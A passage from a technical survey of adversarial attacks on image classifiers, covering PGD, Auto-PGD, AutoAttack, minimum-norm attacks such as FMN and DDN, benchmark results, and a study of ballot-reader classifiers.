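With steps of 0.05, PGD moves to 0.45 and then alternates between 0.40 and 0.45, jumping over the adversarial examples each time, so a thousand steps work no better than two. With steps of 0.001, PGD would reach an adversarial example on step 61, but a run of 20 steps stops at 0.48 and fails.

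Random starting points help. With steps of 0.05, PGD succeeds from starting points in 40% of the allowed range, so five independent restarts find an adversarial example about 92% of the time. Taking a smaller step at the right moment also works. For example, a step of 0.025 from 0.45 reaches 0.425, where the score is −0.05.

In *WITCHcraft* (2019), Chiang, Geiping and colleagues describe iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size. By drawing the step size at random, they got better results than standard PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. Two of them made the loss harder to maximise without making the network robust, so PGD with default settings gave misleading results. The paper recommends an exhaustive search over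 PGD's settings with many random restarts. This requires a lot of computation and depends on how thorough the evaluator is.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted an attack that needs no tuning. Their Auto-PGD leaves the attacker only the number of steps to choose. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point u and then adds part of the previous move:

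uₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (uₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The last term is momentum, which steadies the path while the steps are large. The step size α starts at 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each input value, so the early steps can cross the whole region.

The algorithm then checks its progress at checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last one raised the loss. It also does so if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not increased since. After halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. If the algorithm halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, it falls from 2ε to ε/128.

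These rules would free the PGD run that was stuck between 0.40 and 0.45. Only half of its steps raise the loss, which is below the 75% threshold, so the step size drops to 0.025 at the first checkpoint. The search then returns to 0.45, its best point, and the next step reaches 0.425.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used three different step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. The average gain was small, with 54.00% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best. Switching that version from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the figure to 50.42%, so the loss mattered more than the step-size rule.

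With the margin loss, PGD beat Auto-PGD by more than one percentage point only on networks where steps of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these networks mask their gradients, and that steps this large amount to a random search partly guided by the gradient.

It is also unclear how many steps Auto-PGD needs. Liang and colleagues ran it for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet. The step with the highest loss varied widely between images and often came after the default limit in AutoAttack, the attack suite described below. Some runs might have improved further with more steps. However, a higher loss at a later step does not always lower robust accuracy, because the attack may already have fooled the network.

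### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Cross-entropy loss can vanish when a network's scores are very large, as it did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss prevents this by dividing the margin loss by another difference between scores:

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when the classifier is wrong.

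Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is also −0.5. The original and scaled classifiers therefore have the same DLR loss and gradient at every input. The margin loss also still works under this scaling, although Croce and Hein warn that an extreme enough factor could in principle make it fail.

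One of the CIFAR-10 networks tested had an accuracy of 81.30% on clean images. Auto-PGD reduced this only to 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with a version of the DLR loss. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made ordinary PGD much more effective, which confirms that the scale of the scores had weakened the cross-entropy attack.

The DLR loss needs at least three classes. A classifier that only decides between "harmful" and "harmless" has no third-highest score, so the formula is undefined. Substituting the second-highest score doesn't work, because the ratio is then −1 for every correct answer and +1 for every wrong one, so the gradient is zero.

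No loss based on only two scores can be unaffected by both shifts and rescaling and still give PGD a gradient to follow. If adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, the loss depends only on their difference. If multiplying both by a positive constant also leaves it unchanged, it depends only on the sign of that difference, so it is flat on each side of the decision boundary. With two classes, an attacker therefore has to accept some dependence on scale, and the margin loss is the natural choice.

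### AutoAttack and Square Attack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a suite called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs for 100 steps from a single start.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss runs for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. This version of the loss also uses the fourth-highest score, so it needs at least four classes.
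- FAB is a minimum-norm attack.
- Square Attack uses no gradients and may query the classifier 5,000 times.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for attackers who see only the classifier's scores. At each step, the method changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss improves. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives this loss as the margin loss with its sign reversed, so the attack tries to lower it. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, according to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), and the attack always uses the whole budget.

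Using the whole budget makes random search far more efficient. In the two-input example from the first section, with a budget of 0.15, the classifier mislabelled about one in 860 random points in the allowed square. It also mislabelled one of the square's four corners, so an attacker who picks corners at random succeeds one time in four. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and far too many corners to try at random, so Square Attack changes one patch at a time and keeps the changes that help.

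AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, since a single success proves the network vulnerable on that image. The combined robust accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the one exception, robust accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than in the original test, which used 180 restarts of PGD and required much more computation.

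The table gives robust accuracy for some of the CIFAR-10 networks, at ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost the same.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
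| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, one of two networks | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| New training loss, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

With cross-entropy alone, the last network would have looked the most robust of the six, but targeted DLR fooled it on every image. Square Attack was usually the weakest of these attacks on CIFAR-10, but it did best against k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the network's output discontinuous. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack cut the defended network's accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so even AutoAttack's figure of 18.50% overestimated its robustness.

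On every network tested, targeted DLR was within 12 points of the best single attack. Cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best attack, and Square Attack up to 70.

Croce and Hein also tested six randomised networks, three of them at two budgets, for nine cases in total. For the three networks tested at one budget, they averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and left out FAB, because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo the attack. Randomness had little influence in the other three networks, so they attacked one without averaging and reused the adversarial examples on the other two. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 points in seven.

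The strongest defences were variants of adversarial training, often with extra training data. Several networks whose designers had claimed record robustness did worse than the network Mądry and colleagues originally trained with PGD.

One MNIST network has a true robust accuracy between 93.32% and 93.96% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. A proof guarantees the lower figure, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack gives the upper one. The original paper had reported 96.38%.

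### How evaluators use it now

AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report evaluations of more than 120 networks and invite adaptive attacks from outside researchers, especially where AutoAttack produces a warning that its figure may be too high. This fits Croce and Hein's original advice to treat the suite as a minimum test for any new defence.

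*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the benchmark as unrealistically strong. It reports that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. It also finds that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution increases. The detection result matters for a system that includes a detector, although an attacker who knows about the detector would try to fool it too. It does not change what RobustBench measures, which is the accuracy of a classifier without a detector.

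Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, still used plain PGD to measure the robustness of small clothing-image classifiers, running 20 steps from each of three random starts and keeping the worst result for each image. Durgule considered 20 steps sufficient because the loss had levelled off by then. But the loss also levels off when PGD oscillates between 0.40 and 0.45, so a plateau does not show that the attack has found the maximum.

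### Ballot readers and an unlimited budget

Many voting machines in the United States scan paper ballots and decide whether the voter has filled in each bubble. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six types of undefended classifier for this two-class task and attacked them with Auto-PGD. None of these classifiers runs in a real voting machine. Each attack used 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that the classifier had labelled correctly.

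They trained each type once on clearly blank or filled bubbles and once on a larger set that added artificial borderline marks. They varied the ℓ∞ budget up to 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other image. An attack that works must reduce accuracy to zero at that budget, since it could replace a blank bubble with a filled one.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss failed this test on all three types of convolutional network: the small SimpleCNN and two standard deeper designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-20. The table gives robust accuracy for the five networks that failed.

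| Network | Training images | Cross-entropy, 8/255 | Changed loss, 8/255 | Cross-entropy, 255/255 | Changed loss, 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Clear bubbles | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | With borderline marks | 82.5% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | With borderline marks | 100% | 100% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear bubbles | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | With borderline marks | 30.4% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

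Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to rounding, the same problem that defensive distillation causes. Clear bubbles are so easy to classify that the networks learned to score the two classes very differently. For one marked image, ResNet-20 gave scores of 49.218 and −48.582. Softmax assigns the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the normal range of single-precision numbers, and the software rounded it to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which here is (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so the gradient at the input is also zero.

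A similar image had scores of 18.516 and −18.059. The probability of the wrong class was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer can still represent, so the gradient was not zero. The lower-precision format that graphics cards often use for speed can make the problem of zero gradients worse, but it also occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A random start does not reliably fix it, because the gradient can still be zero after the first step.

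For the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the first gradient was zero on all 1,000 test images. For the one trained with borderline marks, it was zero on 179 of the 1,000. Plain PGD with cross-entropy left the second network with 16.6% accuracy at every budget tried, close to the 17.9% of images with a zero first gradient. Auto-PGD left it with 64.4% accuracy at the unlimited budget. Auto-PGD's much larger first steps may have moved more images to points where the probabilities round to 0 and 1, but the study did not test this explanation.

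The researchers repaired the attack by keeping only the numerator of the DLR loss, which is the margin loss. The repaired attack reduced every network to 0% accuracy with an unlimited perturbation budget.

At a budget of 8/255, repairing the attack made a large difference only for the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks, whose accuracy fell from 30.4% to 0%. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy at that budget even under the repaired attack, and 92.1% at 32/255. An attack that fails with an unlimited budget must be broken, but the classifier may still be hard to fool at small budgets.

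Even an attack with a low success rate can matter in an election. Mahmood and colleagues consider a race with a 2-point margin in which 12% of voters make no choice. Under their assumptions, an attack that makes 10% of the targeted blank bubbles read as marked could reverse the result, so a robust accuracy of 90% would not be enough.

Printing and scanning weakened the attack considerably. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack made all six classifiers trained with borderline marks misclassify every blank bubble when the images were digital. After the images were printed and scanned, accuracy ranged from 0% for a linear classifier to 100% for SimpleCNN and VGG-16.

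### Putting the distance limit into the loss

PGD and Auto-PGD follow the gradient of a loss that takes no account of the budget, and the projection then undoes any part of the step that went too far. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, let the search leave the allowed region temporarily and add a penalty for doing so. Their attack, CGD, minimises

w · L_class + (1 − w) · Σ (overrun)²

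The overrun is how far a colour value falls outside its allowed range, and w sets the balance between fooling the classifier and respecting the limit. Because the overrun is squared, the pull back towards the range grows with the distance outside it.

CGD starts from a random perturbation and moves every colour value by ε in the direction the gradient indicates. It then follows the combined loss, in which L_class dominates at first. The perturbation may exceed the limit, but while it is outside a second, looser threshold, the attack keeps halving w so that the penalty pushes it back. In the last stage, this threshold moves towards the real limit. At every step, the attack also tests a copy of the image rounded to valid colours and clipped to the budget, and it counts a success only if that copy fools the classifier.

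The researchers designed CGD mainly for targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label t. The usual margin loss for such attacks pushes down only the highest-scoring rival of t, and another rival can then take its place. Against one defended network, this kept bringing the prediction back to the same class, ten or more times at some budget, for 226 of 512 images. Lin and colleagues therefore push down every rival that scores at least as high as t:

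L_class = Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ + δ − z_t)

Here δ is a tiny constant that breaks ties. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, CGD found on average 1.2% to 5.1% more adversarial examples than the best version of Auto-PGD with an older loss, depending on the defence. On ImageNet at 8/255, it found 13.6% more. These are relative increases in the number of examples found, not percentage-point drops in robust accuracy. CGD also took 11% to 19% less time.

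The larger gains came mostly from the new loss. When Auto-PGD used the same loss, CGD found only 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples. Lin and colleagues tuned CGD's starting threshold separately for each defence, while Auto-PGD needs no tuning of this kind, so the comparison slightly favours CGD. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where any wrong label counts, CGD's average gain was 0.3% to 2%.

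Against one CIFAR-10 defence, CGD and Auto-PGD each found adversarial examples that the other missed. CGD found an average of 79 per 10,000 attempts that no version of Auto-PGD found, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss found 79 that no other attack did.

CGD would lose much of its advantage against a two-class classifier. The target class would have only one rival, which no other class could replace, and the new loss would just be the margin loss cut off near zero. Only the smaller gain, which comes from how CGD handles the distance limit, could carry over.

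## Searching for the smallest change that alters the label

Minimum-norm attacks search for the robustness radius itself instead of testing one budget at a time. The distance is easy to minimise. The difficulty lies in the condition that the label must change, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives the attacker no gradient. Attackers therefore work with the true class's lead over its strongest rival:

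s(x′) = z_y(x′) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ(x′)

The quantity s is the margin loss with its sign reversed, and the label changes once s falls below zero. In the two-input example, s is the score 3a + 4b − 2.5, which equals 1 at the point (0.5, 0.5). The true radii there are 0.25, 0.20 and about 0.143 for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they push s below zero without moving the input further than necessary.

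### A penalty with a searched weight

Szegedy and colleagues' attack, known as L-BFGS after its optimisation routine, minimises a weighted sum of the distance and the loss. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attacker solves this problem repeatedly with different weights and looks for the one that gives the closest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner's own attack also searches for a weight. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, write its objective essentially as

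minimise d(x, x′) + c · max(s(x′), −κ)

The constant κ sets how far past the boundary the penalty pushes the input. To find the smallest change, the attacker sets κ to zero, so the penalty stops pushing once the label changes.

If the weight c is too small, the minimum falls short of the boundary and the label does not change. In the two-input example with squared ℓ2 distance, the best direction is straight towards the boundary, so only the distance moved, r, is left to choose. The attack minimises r² + c · max(1 − 5r, 0). With c = 0.04, the minimum is at r = 0.10, where the score is still 0.5. From c = 0.08 upwards, the minimum is at exactly 0.20, the true radius.

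A very large weight instead makes the search overshoot. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, the first gradient step jumps to a distance of 0.50, and the search then needs 45 more steps to return to 0.201. The right weight differs from image to image, and the attacker does not know it in advance. Pintor and colleagues ran the attack with nine rounds of binary search for c, allowing up to 250 steps in each.

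On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack could make a standard network assign a chosen wrong label to an image by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can target each one in turn and keep the smallest change that works.

An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during the search. It adds a squared term to the penalty and raises the weight λ for as long as the condition remains unmet. For the two-input example, a basic version alternates between two steps:

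minimise r² + λ·s + (ρ/2)·s² over r, where s = 1 − 5r

λ ← λ + ρ·s

With ρ = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the successive distances are 0.111, 0.160, 0.182 and 0.192, approaching 0.20. λ approaches 0.08, the threshold that the penalty method has to find by trial and error. ALMA, an attack by Jérôme Rony and colleagues, uses an augmented Lagrangian to find adversarial examples. Liang and colleagues instead give the constrained problem to a general-purpose solver, PyGRANSO.

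### Stepping to a linear boundary

If s were exactly linear, the attacker could calculate the radius directly. The distance to the boundary is

s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖_q

where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, which measures how fast the score can fall per unit of distance. For an ℓ1 budget it is the largest entry of the gradient in absolute value, for ℓ2 the gradient's ordinary length, and for ℓ∞ the sum of its absolute entries. In the two-input example, these are the familiar rates of 4, 5 and 7, so one linear step from (0.5, 0.5) recovers all three radii. Under ℓ2 it ends at (0.38, 0.34).

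Real boundaries curve, so one step usually lands short of the boundary or beyond it. DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new point, computing gradients for all the classes and stepping towards the nearest estimated boundary. It stops when the label changes, without then searching for a point closer to the original input. Pintor and colleagues describe DeepFool as fast but say that it does not find competitive solutions.

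FAB, Croce and Hein's minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, keeps searching for a smaller change after it crosses the decision boundary. At each point, it computes a new linear approximation of the boundary and moves along it towards the original image, overshooting slightly so that it lands on the misclassified side. FAB needs gradients for every class, which makes it slow on datasets with many classes.

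### A distance limit that shrinks and grows

DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") is another attack by Rony and colleagues. Each iteration takes a gradient step, rescales the perturbation to a set ℓ2 size, and then lowers that size if the label has changed or raises it if not. Because DDN sets the size separately, it does not need a weight to balance distance against loss.

Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other distances in their fast minimum-norm attack, FMN. Starting from δ = 0, each iteration works as follows:

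1. Compute g, the gradient of s at the current point x + δ.
2. Update the distance limit ε. Before the search has found any adversarial example, use the linear estimate ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + s/‖g‖_q. If the current point is adversarial, save it if it is the closest so far, then shrink the limit to ε(1 − γ), or to the best distance found if that is smaller. If the current point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, raise the limit to ε(1 + γ).
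3. Take a step of length α against the gradient, δ ← δ − α · g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project δ to within the limit ε, and clip the input values to the range from 0 to 1.

Both γ and α shrink over the K iterations along a cosine curve, which for γ is

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

At the end, FMN returns the closest adversarial example it has found.

In the two-input example with ℓ2 distance and α = 1, the first limit is 0.20 and the first step ends at (0.38, 0.34), exactly on the boundary. If the boundary were curved, the search would land to one side of it. Suppose it has overshot to a distance of 0.210 and γ is 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and then 0.04. The limit moves to 0.189, 0.204, 0.194 and 0.202. The search crosses the boundary again at the second and fourth limits, so its best distance falls from 0.210 to 0.202. As γ shrinks, the search gets closer to 0.20.

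DDN always rescales the perturbation to size ε, which hampers the search under distances such as ℓ1, while FMN only enforces an upper limit. FMN also uses the lead s instead of cross-entropy, which makes it less prone to the vanishing gradients that very large scores cause, and it calculates its own starting limit.

Pintor and colleagues found that, on many of the networks they tested, FMN came within 10% of its final median distance after 10 to 30 queries, each being one pass through the network. They also compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks, allowing each attack 1,000 queries. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN fooled one network on 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for PGD. FMN did better in five of the six comparisons and tied with PGD in the other.

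### Walking along the boundary

The attacks so far normally start at the clean image, which is a bad starting point if the gradient there is zero. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an input the classifier already gets wrong, often a real image from another class. A binary search between this input and the clean image finds the boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the clean image.

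At each point x̃, the attack computes the gradient b of s and solves a small optimisation problem for the next step δ:

minimise ‖x̃ + δ − x‖ₚ, subject to s(x̃) + b·δ = 0, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r and x̃ + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first condition keeps the point on the boundary, which is treated as locally flat. The second limits the step to a trust region of radius r, where the flat approximation should be reasonable.

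Suppose someone caps the score of the two-input classifier at 0.5:

s(x) = min(3a + 4b − 2.5, 0.5)

Capping the score changes no labels, so the radii are the same as before. But the uncapped score at (0.5, 0.5) is 1, so the capped score has zero gradient there. PGD cannot leave the point, even with the margin loss, and the linear estimate would divide by zero.

The point (0.1, 0.5) has the wrong label. A binary search from there towards the clean point (0.5, 0.5) reaches the boundary near (0.167, 0.5), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.333 from the clean point. The score on the boundary is zero, well below the cap, so the gradient is (3, 4) again. With steps of at most 0.1, the walk reduces the distance to 0.260, 0.211 and then 0.200, and ends at (0.38, 0.34).

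Brendel and colleagues expect gradients near the boundary to be more reliable, since a defence can flatten the score around clean images without moving the boundary. Their results partly support this. They tested six networks on 1,000 images each and chose ℓ∞ budgets at which the best attack would leave about half the images correctly classified. On a network trained with logit pairing, a defence that makes the loss harder to maximise, accuracy was 53.3% under PGD and 42.5% under the boundary walk. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 57.1% and 57.0%. But on an undefended ImageNet network, accuracy was also lower under the boundary walk, at 37.0% compared with 51.0% under PGD, so the boundary walk's advantage does not depend on a defence that masks gradients.

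A start near the boundary does not help if the gradient is missing there too, as it is when a defence rounds its input.

### A radius for every image

A fixed-budget attack gives robust accuracy at one budget per run. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image, and the evaluator can use these distances to calculate robust accuracy at any budget. Suppose an attack on five images, one of them already misclassified, gives ℓ∞ distances of 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255. Plotting robust accuracy against budget gives a robustness curve.

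Each point on the curve is an upper bound, as are the distances from which the curve is computed. The median distance is a common summary, since it is the budget at which the attack fools the classifier on half the images.

The table gives the median distances Pintor and colleagues found on two networks adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues. For each image, Pintor and colleagues ran every attack with 10 to 16 combinations of settings and starting points and kept the smallest distance.

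| Attack | MNIST, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | MNIST, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.22 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| DDN | 1.71 | 0.64 | not tested | not tested |
| FAB | 1.36 | 0.66 | 0.337 | 0.033 |
| Boundary walk | 1.34 | 0.63 | 0.330 | 0.032 |
| FMN | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.339 | 0.032 |

The attacks give nearly the same results on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, using only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have given an ℓ2 radius more than three times as large as the one FMN found. FMN did slightly worse than the boundary walk on the MNIST network under ℓ∞. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images may hinder FMN's first steps on networks like this one.

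### Searches that find nothing, and searches that stop too far away

When a fixed-budget attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget. A minimum-norm search with no upper limit on distance rules out that explanation. Unless the classifier gives every valid input the same label, an input with a different label always exists, so a search that returns nothing has failed, however robust the classifier is. Raising a fixed budget to 255/255 in the ballot-reader tests relied on the same argument.

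Success at unlimited distance is a much weaker result. The search may have found a wrong label far away and missed a much closer one. Consider a classifier with one input and the score

s(x) = min(5(x − 0.3), 40(0.55 − x))

The label is wrong below 0.30 and above 0.55. From a clean input of 0.5, the nearest adversarial examples lie just above 0.55, so the true radius is 0.05. But the score at 0.5 is 1 and rises to the right with a slope of 5, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves left and reaches the boundary at 0.30. DeepFool, FMN and a penalty method would return a radius of 0.20, four times the true one, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the input is robust at a budget of 0.10.

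Smaller steps or more iterations do not help, since 0.30 is a local solution. A binary search that starts from an input of 1 finds the boundary at 0.55, but one that starts from 0 finds 0.30 again. With many inputs, there are far more local solutions where a search can get stuck. The usual remedy is to try several starting points and several attacks, then keep the smallest distance found.

### AttackBench

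Different teams' tests have favoured different attacks. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues reported a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15 for their own attack, while Pintor and colleagues got 1.34 for the same attack and 1.23 for FMN. The two teams may have used different images, and they chose different settings and starting points.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under common rules. The implementations came from six public libraries and the attacks' designers. The team tested them on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, mostly with default settings, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and saves the adversarial example closest to the original image, because some implementations return their last attempt even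 when an earlier one was better. For fixed-budget attacks, the team searched for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds.

The benchmark scores an attack by comparing its robustness curve with that of an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. If A is the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the best curve, ρ the accuracy on clean images and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, the score is

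optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores 0%. Suppose the best distances for three correctly classified images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so ε₀ is 0.3. An attack that finds distances of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 scores 83%, and one that finds twice the best distance on each image scores 33%.

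No attack scored 100% on average across the networks, so combining attacks still helps. On CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first place under ℓ2 with 92.9%. Under ℓ∞, the targeted and ordinary versions of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so these results show that searching over the budget can give good radii. Nearly all of the leading attacks used step sizes that didn't depend on the size of the gradient, and none of the attacks that placed first used a fixed step size.

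The same attack could score very differently depending on whose code the team ran:

| Attack and test | Higher score | Lower score | Difference noted by Cinà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original) | 25.6% (ART) | ART uses five random starts by default and runs out of passes |
| Auto-PGD, ℓ2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original) | DLR loss in AdvLib, cross-entropy in the original |
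| Auto-PGD, ℓ∞, ImageNet | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original) | The same difference in loss |
| FMN, ℓ2, undefended CIFAR-10 network | 97.6% (original) | 66.2% (Foolbox) | None given |

Several implementations failed the test with no limit on distance. Foolbox's implementation of the boundary walk fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network on only 5.4% of images under ℓ2. It averaged 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, so it apparently never started the walk. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence about the method, which had done well in tests by Brendel and colleagues and by Pintor and colleagues.

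Another library's version of Auto-PGD, from TorchAttacks, succeeded on 5.2% of images from the same network. It made one forward pass per image, so its successes were probably only images that the network already got wrong. When Cinà and colleagues ran images one at a time instead of in batches, the same code was among the best under ℓ∞, which suggests a fault in how it handles batches. They also list an optimality of 66% for the failed ℓ∞ run, although their formula should give a score close to zero. Scores for implementations with low success rates are therefore unreliable.

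When distance is unlimited, an attack can succeed on nearly every image without finding small perturbations, as happened on the k-winners-take-all network. Under ℓ2, Foolbox's DeepFool found an adversarial example for every image, but its optimality was 0.9%. AdvLib's FAB succeeded on 98.2% of images, with an optimality of 1.2%. For both attacks, nearly all the distances were far larger than the best ones found. ALMA also succeeded on every image, but its optimality was 37.6%, compared with 98.9% on the undefended network.

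AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 95.8% for optimality on the k-winners-take-all network, which means only that it came close to the best gradient-based result. AttackBench does not include Square Attack, which uses no gradients and did better than Auto-PGD against this defence in Croce and Hein's tests. The true radii may therefore be well below AttackBench's best distances. Optimality ranks the tested attacks fairly, but it does not measure how far the best one is from the true radius.

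### What tuning adds to FMN

Default settings may also make an attack weaker. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) rebuilt FMN in *HO-FMN* so that its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule are interchangeable, which gave 12 combinations. For each network and combination, they ran 32 trials to find the settings that gave the smallest median ℓ∞ distance. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings using a statistical model fitted to the earlier trials. They then ran the three best combinations on 1,000 new images.

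On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the best tuned version of FMN left robust accuracy 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points lower than plain FMN did at a budget of 8/255. Most of these best versions used the DLR loss. Plain FMN would have overstated the robustness of all nine networks, since the better of two Auto-PGD versions also left accuracy 1.9 to 3.3 points lower than plain FMN did.

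Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat Auto-PGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, taking the best of three tuned attacks on the test images. Used alone, the combination that ranked first during tuning beat Auto-PGD on four networks, tied on one and lost on four. On three ImageNet networks at a budget of 4/255, the first-ranked combination beat Auto-PGD each time, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Tuned FMN is thus about as strong as Auto-PGD at a single budget on CIFAR-10, and it also gives the whole robustness curve.

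To get a similar curve from Auto-PGD, the team ran a five-step binary search over the budget for each image. This took 18 to 20 seconds on a batch of 128 images, while tuned FMN took about 5. The median distance was 0.054 for Auto-PGD and 0.053 for FMN. The binary search could locate each radius only to within 1/255, or about 0.004, so this difference is too small to show that FMN found closer adversarial examples.

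The 5 seconds also exclude tuning, which took about 263 seconds for one combination on one network. Tuning therefore saves time only when the evaluator has many batches to attack. With a single batch, the binary search with Auto-PGD is much faster overall.

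## General-purpose solvers for constrained optimisation

PGD handles the perturbation budget by projection, and FAB handles the label constraint by stepping along an estimate of the decision boundary. Both rely on formulas that exist only for a few distances, and they usually stop after a fixed number of steps even if they have not converged. A general-purpose solver accepts any objective and any list of constraints, and checks its solution before reporting success. Liang and colleagues applied one such solver, PyGRANSO, to fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks.

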